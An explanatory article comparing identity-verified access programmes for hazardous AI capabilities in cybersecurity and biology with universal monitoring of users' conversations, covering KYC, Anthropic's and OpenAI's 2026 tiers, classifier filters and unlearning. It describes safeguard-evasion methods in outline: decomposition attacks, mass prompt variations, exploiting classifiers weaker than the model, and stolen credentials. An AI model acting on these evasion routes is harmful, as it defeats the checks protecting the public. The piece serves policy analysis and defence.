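# Identity-verified access to hazardous AI capabilities as an alternative to monitoring everyone's conversations

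## What does it mean to check people instead of reading conversations?

Identity-verified access is a way to limit the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) models. The company that runs a model reserves its most hazardous abilities for people and institutions whose identity and purpose it has checked. The more familiar method is to inspect what users type and what the model answers, and to refuse or investigate whatever looks dangerous. Both methods aim at dual-use capabilities, which serve legitimate research or defence but could also help someone cause serious harm. The main examples are in biology and cybersecurity. Several developers now use the two methods together, so it is still unclear how far checking some people could replace inspecting everyone's text.

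### The same question from two people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer wants to know because a vaccine has to present those features to the immune system. Someone hoping to alter a virus to evade existing immunity would want the same answer, and would have no reason to word the question differently. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this example to describe a problem that no filter can solve by analysing the text more closely, because whether to answer depends on who is asking and why, and the text doesn't contain that information.

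A company that has only the text will therefore mistakenly turn away some vaccine designers and answer some attackers. An attacker can even split a request that any filter would stop into a series of ordinary questions, then combine the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

Users can explain why they are asking, and models take explanations into account. But anyone can type "I work at a vaccine laboratory", and Wybitul points out that whatever a system infers from the prompt or the chat history comes from the user. A long and consistent history of laboratory work is harder to fake than one sentence, though a patient attacker could probably do it. Wybitul proposes refusing risky questions by default and answering them only for people with credentials from outside the conversation. Moderately risky topics would require an ordinary identity check, and the riskiest would require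 a biosafety certification. The paper's title is overstated, since Wybitul calls the paper a high-level proposal and has not tested it.

### What content monitoring consists of

People who object to AI companies "reading their chats" may be objecting to different things. Content monitoring, which means inspecting users' prompts and a model's outputs, has four steps, and each exposes something different.

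1. Automated scanning. A safety classifier, which is a separate AI model, reads a prompt or an output as it passes. It can block the exchange or trigger a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. No person sees the text and the company need not keep it. What can outlast the request is the verdict, a record that a certain account asked something a machine judged dangerous, and the machine is sometimes wrong. Wybitul gives a rate of around 0.5% of queries wrongly refused for one such system, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

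2. Retention. The company stores prompts and outputs for a time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by default keeps logs for up to 30 days on customers who build on its models through its programming interface. The logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier verdicts. Storage exposes the text to anyone who can reach it later, whether a thief or a court, and OpenAI keeps logs longer where the law requires it.

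3. Linking across sessions. Software compares requests made at different times, sometimes from different accounts. In Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company, which makes the Claude models, explains why it wants this. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and an espionage campaign may show up only across many requests. Linking also exposes the most about innocent users. One question seldom gives away an unannounced drug target or a hole in a client's network, but a month of questions might.

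4. Human review. An employee or contractor reads the conversation, and a person can recognise a name and remember it. Anthropic limits this step, for its most capable models, to a small set of approved reviewers and records every access in a log that they cannot alter. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, gives an idea of what a reader can come across: leaked OpenAI documents and real prompts showed people reading ChatGPT conversations that could include sensitive personal information. Those readers were working to improve OpenAI's models. The story is evidence of what ordinary chats contain, and says little about how staff who hunt for misuse behave.

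Universal content monitoring means applying these steps to all users, whether or not anything about them is suspicious.

Companies already sell the steps separately. OpenAI offers approved business customers zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store prompts and outputs after it has processed a request. It still scans each request individually. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a way to add linking without human review. Automated systems look for patterns in text that stays in storage the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. The company's terms also allow the opposite combination, in which OpenAI may store whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it, for specific customers where it sees a severe risk. Under all of these arrangements, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags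 as possible child sexual abuse material and reviews them by hand.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In June 2026 it began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero data retention. Businesses objected, and in September it announced a system that would leave the stored data in the customer's own cloud. It still supports linking. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* maintains that effective detection means storing data long enough to correlate it "across time and accounts", and Anthropic still lists a minimum of 30 days as the default. In both companies' designs, software that the company wrote has to read the text to find anything in it.

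Whether identity checks can replace content monitoring has to be answered separately for scanning, retention, linking and human review. Scanning looks hardest to remove, because a system has to detect that a member of the public has requested a restricted capability before it can block the request. Retention and linking exist largely to catch what scanning misses in a single request, so they are less necessary if attackers cannot reach the capability. Human reviewers often have to guess from a transcript whether someone is a genuine researcher, and a credential is better evidence of that.

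### Where know-your-customer checks come from

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are checks of who a customer is and what they intend to do with a service. The model is banking, where the aim is to stop criminals from moving money through accounts that nobody can trace to them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard, and its Caribbean counterpart reproduces the text in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*. Banks may not keep anonymous accounts. They have to

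- verify the customer's identity from reliable, independent documents or data;
- find out who ultimately owns or controls a customer that is a company;
- understand the purpose of the relationship;
- go on scrutinising transactions for as long as the relationship lasts, to see whether they fit what the bank knows.

A bank that cannot do this must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and should consider reporting them.

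A bank checks customers more thoroughly when the risk is higher. It may ask a higher-risk customer where their money came from and the reasons for particular transactions, require a senior manager's approval, and monitor the account more closely. For a lower-risk customer, it may verify identity after opening the account and update its records less often. FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, connects these duties through a "customer risk profile". The bank works out what transactions to expect from the customer and uses that as a baseline for identifying suspicious ones.

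In finance, then, KYC makes monitoring more useful rather than replacing it, because a bank can recognize an unusual payment only if it knows what the customer normally does. Under the international standard, a customer who is low risk for identification is not automatically low risk for ongoing monitoring. *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) describes software that flags transactions and compliance officers who decide which flags matter, with false alarms as a key difficulty. The later discussion of monitoring approved AI users covers how well this system catches criminals.

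A bank checks every customer, but most proposals to adapt the banking model to AI would check only people who want a hazardous capability, which is a large part of their appeal. The material under scrutiny also differs, since a payment record shows an amount and two parties, while a conversation can hold a medical history or an unpublished paper.

Even the banking version met resistance. In December 1998 four US agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a "Know Your Customer" rule. They withdrew it in March 1999 after an unprecedented number of comments, most of them about the privacy of the information banks would collect. The customer due diligence rule that US banks now follow took effect in 2016, and banks had until May 2018 to comply.

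### From structured access to differential access

The idea of controlling who uses an AI model, as well as what the model will do, predates the current programmes. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set it out when the usual debate was about whether to publish a model or keep it secret. It proposed letting people use a model through a company's servers without giving them a copy. The company could then change the rules later or withdraw a capability that turned out to be unsafe, which it could not do with a downloaded copy.

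To keep its language model from giving medical diagnoses, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, which Shevlane treats as a limit built into the software. Or it could vet its users and turn away anyone who planned to use the model for diagnosis, which Shevlane calls a procedural control. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was an early example of procedural control. Users needed approval, and OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order, which have to screen orders because a customer could in theory want the DNA for a weapon.

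Shevlane did not present vetting as a substitute for monitoring. In Shevlane's account, a developer can enforce rules about use because it can see how people use the model and cut off those who break the rules, though it could do this monitoring in ways that protect privacy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures, likewise describes structured access as a central access point where a provider can watch usage, filter inputs and outputs, and revoke access after misuse.

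In 2025, cybersecurity specialists proposed a version of the idea called differential access, which would give defenders earlier or wider access than others. They worried that if a company blocked every risky security capability, defenders would lose those tools while attackers could turn to open or stolen models. Under their proposal, a developer would promote access to low-risk capabilities for everyone, manage access to riskier ones by tiers, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a select few.

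The process resembles a bank's checks on its customers. A defender applies and explains the intended use. The developer, or an independent body acting for it, approves or rejects the application after checking, for example, the organisation's legal status, its security practices and the background of the staff who will use the model. Approval could lapse unless the defender is regularly revalidated, or could last only until a particular job is done, such as finding and fixing the flaws in one piece of software. Users prove who they are again at each login, for instance with a hardware key, and for the riskiest models perhaps only at a secured terminal. But the proposal would not replace monitoring. Users of the more powerful tiers would have to accept more detailed logging than the public, partly in case someone steals their credentials. The proposal's proponents acknowledged that many defenders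 would dislike this, since their prompts may describe their clients' weaknesses.

### The case for replacement

None of these proposals, then, replaced monitoring with checks. The argument that checks could replace it rests on how few people need the hazardous capability. Wybitul considered a badly tuned system that demanded verification for every query about pathogens, and estimated from Claude usage data that only 0.85% of queries would require it. A figure from a deployed system is higher but still small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands some requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports the company's statement that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

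Neither figure is a count of people. If 5% of sessions were flagged at random, a user with twenty sessions would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. But flags aren't random, and someone whose harmless question triggers a filter doesn't need a biosafety certificate, so the group that would have to apply is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. The differential-access proposal estimated that the independent security researchers and academics who might qualify could number in the tens of thousands.

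According to this argument, many of these people already have an employer, a certification or a professional record that a company can check. Wybitul estimates that basic identity verification costs under $2 per user. The company pays this once, whereas monitoring continues for as long as the service runs. A credential is also better evidence than anything a user can type. If the company offers the public a model that cannot do the dangerous things (the public tier) and keeps the full model for approved users (the gated tier), it has much less reason to store and link everyone else's conversations.

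The phrase "cannot do the dangerous things" is the weak point, because Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ in the safeguards around it. Wybitul's own design also classifies the model's outputs to detect when someone has strayed into a restricted category. Wybitul also argues that if a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, no legitimate user is worse off than before. That argument holds regardless, but it supports adding verification, and removing the monitoring would need a further argument.

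Even if the public tier were safe without monitoring, the gate would have drawbacks. It would reduce privacy by tying legal identities to the most sensitive questions anyone asks a model, and Wybitul concedes that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks. It could also exclude good researchers, since some countries do not issue the certifications a company might demand, and some researchers may have no institution to vouch for them.

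The last objection is that identity checks can miss insiders and stolen accounts. A check establishes who opened an account, but it cannot show whether an honest applicant will later decide to misuse it or whether someone else is using it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved the theft or misappropriation of business customers' credentials, and such cases are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

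## How do the access programmes of 2026 decide who gets in?

The companies that run these programmes require very different amounts of proof, depending on what the applicant wants to do. As of early December 2026, an independent security researcher who wants Claude to stop interrupting malware analysis needs a government photo ID, a phone that can take a selfie and a description of the work. A firm that wants Claude's help in breaking into computer networks has to show a professional record as well. Anthropic and the US government together review applicants who want permission to test power grids or interbank payment systems.

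OpenAI publishes less about what it looks for in applicants, but it also reserves its most permissive models for organisations. In biology, both companies now take applications, though OpenAI takes them only from organisations.

### How the cyber programmes took shape

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its most capable model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that secure the world's most critical software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this would give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

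Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which gave all vetted security teams the same looser safeguards on the company's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic split this programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. Glasswing's members moved into the highest tier and did not have to reapply for the current models.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, worked in May. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with filters that blocked less of their work. A smaller group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure, got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two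 tiers, Blue and Red, under the name Daybreak.

OpenAI has narrowed access for individuals, while Anthropic has widened it. When OpenAI launched Blue and Red, it described both as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations in the spring, but by the autumn individual bug hunters could apply to use it, though most offensive work was still blocked.

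### An application to Anthropic

Clients pay penetration-testing firms to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A small firm of this kind might want Claude to write exploits, which are code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) places that work under Red Team Access, its middle tier.

One administrator applies for the whole firm through an online portal. The application has to come from the account where the firm will use the model, because approval does not carry over to its other accounts. The administrator shows a physical photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the firm's legal name, address and business registration number.

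Next, the firm has to show that it really does this work. Any one of four things will do, if it is in the firm's own name:

- authority to assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws;
- full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams;
- a recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE;
- a testing accreditation, such as the one from the industry body CREST.

A firm with none of these can still qualify if its registration is at least a year old, it has public information about its testing services, and at least two of its testers hold offensive security certifications. It must also send a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

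A company's in-house red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, has to meet different requirements. It must prove that the employer runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

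Other parts of the application rely on the firm's own statements. The firm describes its work, accepts the terms and attests to six security controls, including background checks on staff. It can't edit the application after submitting it.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand had slowed reviews by early December. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier get it in the meantime. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

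Before anyone at an approved firm gets access, the firm's administrator has to assign the programme to a particular workspace, a separate area of the account, and add the people who need it. The limit is 75 people, counting every administrator, and everyone has to belong to the team named in the application. If the firm goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until the number is back to 75 or fewer.

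The firm's initial approval covers work on its own code and infrastructure, along with independent bug hunting, but it must apply again before using Claude on clients' systems in paid work. Under the usual arrangement, which Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic aims to answer these applications in about a week. A firm that uses Claude for clients without this second approval can lose its place in the programme.

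Anthropic separates the two approvals because it sees the greatest risk in direct access to the model, which lets a malicious user try to steer it. Someone who receives only a suggested patch can't ask for an exploit instead. Anthropic has applied the same idea to some customers outside the programme. Since August, businesses on its Enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos scan their code and return a list of flaws with proposed fixes, but they can't prompt it themselves.

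### The tiers above and below

Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a reported flaw is real. It is the only tier open to individuals. Applicants complete the identity check, describe what they do and accept the terms, but do not have to submit certificates or past work. Organisations also attest to two security controls. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, which suggests the review is fairly light.

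Specialized Access is for testing systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfers. Most operators need help with defence, which the lowest tier covers, so running a power grid isn't enough to qualify. An applicant has to show that it has authority to test such systems and explain which necessary tasks Red Team Access still blocks. The tier allows at most 25 users. Anthropic reviews applications jointly with the US government and sets no target for how long this takes.

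Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its rules also change quickly. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), applicants filled in a single form, and the company placed them in the highest tier they qualified for. By December, applicants chose a tier and prepared the evidence for it.

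Users can also lose access without doing anything wrong. In 2026 Mythos 5 became unavailable to Anthropic's customers. The company restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved, under a headline announcing that export controls had been lifted.

### An application to OpenAI

Individuals and governments apply to OpenAI's Daybreak through separate forms, and businesses apply inside the product. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. Individuals must be at least 18. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it wants help with and the account it will use, along with "verification or trust information". OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. A contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access.

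Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't publish a list of acceptable certificates, so applicants have a harder time predicting whether they will get in, and outsiders can't easily judge how strict the admission process is.

After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator still has to enable the looser safeguards for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user also has to turn on a switch, which is off by default, before sending a request under them. An approved employee can therefore do ordinary work under the ordinary safeguards.

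The effect of approval depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, Blue members get the same safeguards as the public. Red reduces refusals on Astra too. Red members can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and extra security checks. OpenAI doesn't explain why Blue doesn't reduce refusals on its newest models. The most likely reason is that they are better at attacking systems, so a mistaken approval would do more harm.

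Members may use Daybreak only internally. They may not build it into customer products or resell it, and they need explicit permission to test other people's systems. OpenAI has a separate partner scheme for security companies. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that the scheme let companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM use the models in their products and in work for customers.

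### Why lifting the filters may change little

A safety classifier outside the model may block a request for dangerous help, or the model itself may refuse because its developer trained it to. A trusted-access programme that removes only the classifier leaves the trained refusals in place.

When OpenAI launched Blue and Red, it measured the difference with a test it calls the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The company sent models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine or chaining several exploits, and counted how often they complied (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

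| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI describes Blue as removing the external guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, and Sol still refused nearly everything. OpenAI got a large change only by training a different model to refuse less. One of its examples was a request for a tool to bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt cookies saved by Chrome. Sol refused with and without the external guardrails. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

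OpenAI designed the test, chose the requests and ran them on its own models. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so the gap between 1.5% and 2.0% could be due to chance. The test also covers only the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't show how useful Blue is for reviewing code or analysing malware, which is what most of its members would want it for.

Trusted access has made a visible difference on milder requests. In May OpenAI published an example in which a user asked for a working exploit for a public flaw in React, a widely used web programming library. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused, while the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asked for an attack on a live address, that version also refused, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. OpenAI chose these examples to show the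 differences between the tiers as clearly as possible.

The completion rate measures how often a model complies with requests, and is little evidence of its skill. In OpenAI's other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol did better on a harder exploitation task under the standard limit on steps. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter reports. Much of what a Red member gains is therefore a model that will do what Sol was already capable of doing. That is still a lot to hand over, since OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in one popular operating system's core that could let an attacker gain extra privileges.

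Anthropic mostly loosens safeguards for approved users instead of giving them a separately trained model, but it too warns them to expect some model refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows.

### Getting in for biology

The biology programmes admit researchers whose work the standard safeguards interrupt. The number of such researchers depends on how strictly the company sets its filters. In September the vendor IntuitionLabs reported that an August update had cut the number of biology requests rerouted from Claude to a weaker model by roughly 85%. The requests still rerouted were in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecule design.

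Access to the restricted model may make little difference for most scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for the public Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. A virologist would presumably notice a much bigger difference than this average suggests.

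OpenAI's first route, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, was limited to selected institutions that already had service agreements, and they requested an application through their account representative. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company looked at an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved users got more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still blocked anything associated with making weapons.

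Only organisations can apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research, using a public form titled *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The person who fills it in must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply for the organisation. The proposed research must fit the institution's mission, and OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval or at any time afterwards. The organisation declares that its answers are true, promises to report changes, and makes commitments about reporting misconduct and overseeing its staff.

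The approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public-health work, genomics, biosafety research, regulatory work and supervised teaching. Almost any legitimate life-science organisation could do work on that list, so most of the screening must concern the organisation and its particular proposal. A customer that gives false information breaches the contract. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, and the customer must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over the customer's misuse of its access.

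Approval under this scheme gives access to OpenAI's mainline models for biology. OpenAI's most capable biology models, offered under the name GPT-Rosalind, require a separate application. As in cybersecurity, a company that has passed one check may have to pass another before it can use the strongest tools.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs still described it as invite-only in early September, but by late November Anthropic was telling life-science researchers that they could apply through it for Mythos 5.2's advanced capabilities. Anthropic also described the model as available to "vetted organizations", so a scientist without an institution may still have trouble getting in.

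The Cyber Verification Program changes only Claude's cyber safeguards, so the restrictions on biology still apply in full, even to members of the top tier. Anthropic also checks scientists' credentials for a more ordinary purpose, to decide who qualifies for its team plan for scientists. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the plan is open only to principal investigators, or their equivalents, at academic or nonprofit institutions. Once verified, they can add the other researchers in their laboratory.

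### The programmes side by side

| Programme or tier | Who may apply | Evidence required | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses, governments | Identity or organisation check, intended use; more on request | Fewer refusals in defensive work on some models | Looser safeguards on the newest models; use for customers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | As for Blue, with a review for the higher tier | GPT-5.6-Cyber; fewer refusals on the newest general models | GPT-6 Cyber without separate approval; testing without permission |
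| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of flaws | Exploit development, penetration testing |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Business check plus proof of a testing record or programme | Penetration testing, exploit development | Testing of critical infrastructure; work for clients without separate approval |
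| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, reasons the lower tier falls short; joint review with the US government | Testing of critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose | Mainline models for approved biology work | Uses outside the approved application; GPT-Rosalind |
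| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers | Vetting by Anthropic | Advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.2 | Advanced cyber capabilities, which need the other programme |

Anthropic bans data destruction, denial of service, physical damage, extortion and election interference in all three of its cyber tiers.

### What the checks can establish

These programmes are good at establishing who someone is. A passport and a live selfie connect an account to a person, and a registration number connects it to a company. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider run a command to prove they control the cloud account they want to link. Someone could still forge or borrow a document.

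Affiliation is also fairly easy to check. Anthropic tells organisations to apply from their own email domain if they have one, and it requires the name on the evidence to match the applicant's. A certification directory or a credit in the CVE catalogue shows that the people have done similar work before, and such a record takes time and money to fake.

Purpose is harder to verify because the applicant states it. A reviewer can check whether it fits the applicant, and would have reason to doubt a property company that wants help with viruses. But a plausible purpose may still be false. At Anthropic's lowest tier, individuals describe their work without providing professional evidence, so the company relies on much the same kind of claim about purpose that a user could make in a chat, except that the applicant has shown a passport. A dishonest applicant therefore has more to lose, which may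 deter many people whom the form would never catch.

No document shows what someone intends to do. Anthropic's rules for all three tiers prohibit requests "with stated malicious intent", which will catch only attackers who state their intent. To make up for this, the contracts include penalties such as loss of access and, in OpenAI's biology terms, a duty to cover costs. These penalties work on people who expect to be caught and have a business to protect, but they would do little to stop someone planning a single catastrophic act.

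An application cannot establish whether a firm, even an honest one, is authorised to do a particular job. In OpenAI's example of an attack on a live address, the request did not show who owned the machine, and GPT-5.5-Cyber would have received the same request whether or not the user had the owner's written permission. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An application can establish identity before the work begins, but the targets and permissions change with every job. After approval, the AI company therefore has to take its customer's word for them or look at what the customer is doing.

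## Can a gate work if nobody scans what the public types?

Checking applicants protects a capability only if people who never apply can't reach it. Someone who wants help breaking into a network, and expects Anthropic to reject their application, can open an ordinary account and ask there. The company can prevent this by putting one model behind a filter that it lifts for approved users, giving the public a model that never learned the dangerous skill, or building the skill into a separate tool and controlling who uses it. Only the filter requires the company to scan everyone's requests, and it is the method Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rely on.

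### One model behind a filter

Claude Fable, the filtered version of Claude Mythos, uses classifiers to check what the user asks for and what the model begins to produce. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. If a classifier detected one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. The November version, Fable 5.2, works much the same way. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, it still hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

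Approved users get the same model with some of the classifiers switched off. At launch, the defenders in Project Glasswing used it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to offer some biologists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place. In effect, the gate is a separate setting on each account for each hazardous subject.

Classifiers account for most of the difference between the tiers. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks while the classifiers were blocking requests, though the testers did not try to evade the classifiers. Anthropic says that when no classifier fires, as in the great majority of sessions, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. If the company stopped scanning, the public would have something close to Mythos 5, limited only by the model's trained refusals.

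The gate makes the classifiers' job easier. Before Fable, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, so its classifiers had to pick those out from ordinary biology. Fable 5 at first handed off most biology and chemistry requests, dangerous or not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" for cybersecurity, in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

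A company can use such a blunt filter if the people it inconveniences still get an answer from a good model and can apply for the better one. The record it leaves may also do less harm, since a note that someone asked about virology reveals little about them, while a note that they asked about biological weapons could hurt them later. But far more people end up with a record. Anthropic has been narrowing the filter, and Pogorelec reports about 55% fewer blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

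A filtered model removes at most some of the human review, one of the four monitoring steps, because genuine researchers can apply for verified access. Scanning has to stay on for everyone because users have bypassed the safeguards of public models, including Fable's, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune. Retention and linking have to stay for the same reason. Scanning everyone also gives a company another reason to store what it scanned. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5, it wanted the stored data partly to find harmless requests that the classifiers had flagged by mistake.

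For about two months in 2026, Anthropic ran a gate that did not depend on scanning the public. From April until the June launch, only Glasswing's members and a few others could use Claude Mythos Preview, and everyone else had weaker models. Outsiders couldn't trick the model into hacking for them because they had no access to it. But they also couldn't use it for programming, drug research or anything else, and very little of that is dangerous. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models this capable to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It chose to scan everyone's use so that the public could have the harmless uses.

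### A public model that never learned the skill

A company could also withhold a single subject and release the rest. An AI safety researcher proposed this for biology in 2024. The company would remove biological text, especially on virology and synthetic biology, from the training data, then test the model to confirm that it knew little biology. For customers who need help with biology, the company would train a copy of the model further on the removed text and offer it through a separate endpoint, with KYC checks, monitoring and the threat of prosecution. The main service would have little biological capability to protect.

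The researcher thought a company could police such an endpoint even with fairly poor detectors, assuming that amateurs trying to build a biological weapon would need many answers, probably hundreds. Suppose staff can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and each harmful request from a skilled attacker has just a 5% chance of being among them. If the attack takes 100 requests, the chance that all of them escape review is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The company would catch the attacker the other 99.4% of the time, because one caught request is enough to ban them and call the police.

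This calculation assumes that the detectors' chance of catching each request is independent of the others. In practice, an attacker who finds wording that the detectors miss will keep using it, so the true chance of catching them would be lower. The result also depends heavily on the number of requests. If five very good answers were enough, the same detectors would catch the attacker only 23% of the time, and this case looks more plausible than it did in 2024 because models can now carry out whole scientific tasks. Even under the original calculation, about one attacker in 200 would get through on average. The researcher proposed closing the endpoint, or paying for much better detection, whenever more than three criminal investigations were open at once.

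The researcher did not expect the same separation to work for cybercrime, because the main model would probably be capable of it whatever the company did. That seems right, since finding a flaw to fix it and finding one to exploit it both start with reading the code the same way. Anthropic ran into this overlap even with a filter, when a classifier it trained in June 2026 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Removing the skill from the model would presumably disrupt programming much more than a filter does.

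Under the 2024 proposal, a company would therefore keep monitoring everyone for cybercrime, though with less reliable detectors. Cybercriminals need many requests to do serious damage, and the researcher estimated that a company could limit losses to under $100 million by keeping harmful requests below about 100,000. In biology, a few hundred could be too many. The researcher acknowledged that privacy might be an obstacle and suggested that users should learn to think of requests to powerful models as no more private than emails to a contractor.

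Giving approved users a separate model isn't enough to put a company in this category. The public GPT-5.6 Sol has much of the same skill as GPT-5.6-Cyber, so OpenAI still has to guard Sol with refusals and classifiers.

### Dividing up what a model knows

Wybitul suggests dividing access more finely than a single biology endpoint would. Experts would break a hazardous topic into components of knowledge and assign each one a risk level and a required credential. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it lists the precursors of weapons as well as the weapons. The most secure way to enforce the categories would be to train a separate model for each set of permissions, because an attacker can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't contain. But a company might then have to maintain dozens of models.

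Wybitul's alternative is a single model with a separate compartment for each category. The company would build it as follows.

1. It removes the hazardous knowledge from an existing model, which researchers call unlearning.
2. It trains a new model to imitate that one, and gives the new model a small expert module for each hazardous category.
3. During this training it uses gradient routing. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers after each example, and gradient routing confines the adjustments from virology texts, say, to the virology module.
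4. When a user asks about virology, the virology module switches on. Software outside the model detects this and looks up whether the account has permission. If it doesn't, the answer stops.

An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge stored in it. An ordinary classifier lacks this protection. Companies tend to use classifiers that are weaker than the model they guard because they run faster, and an attacker can exploit this with a request that the model understands but the classifier doesn't.

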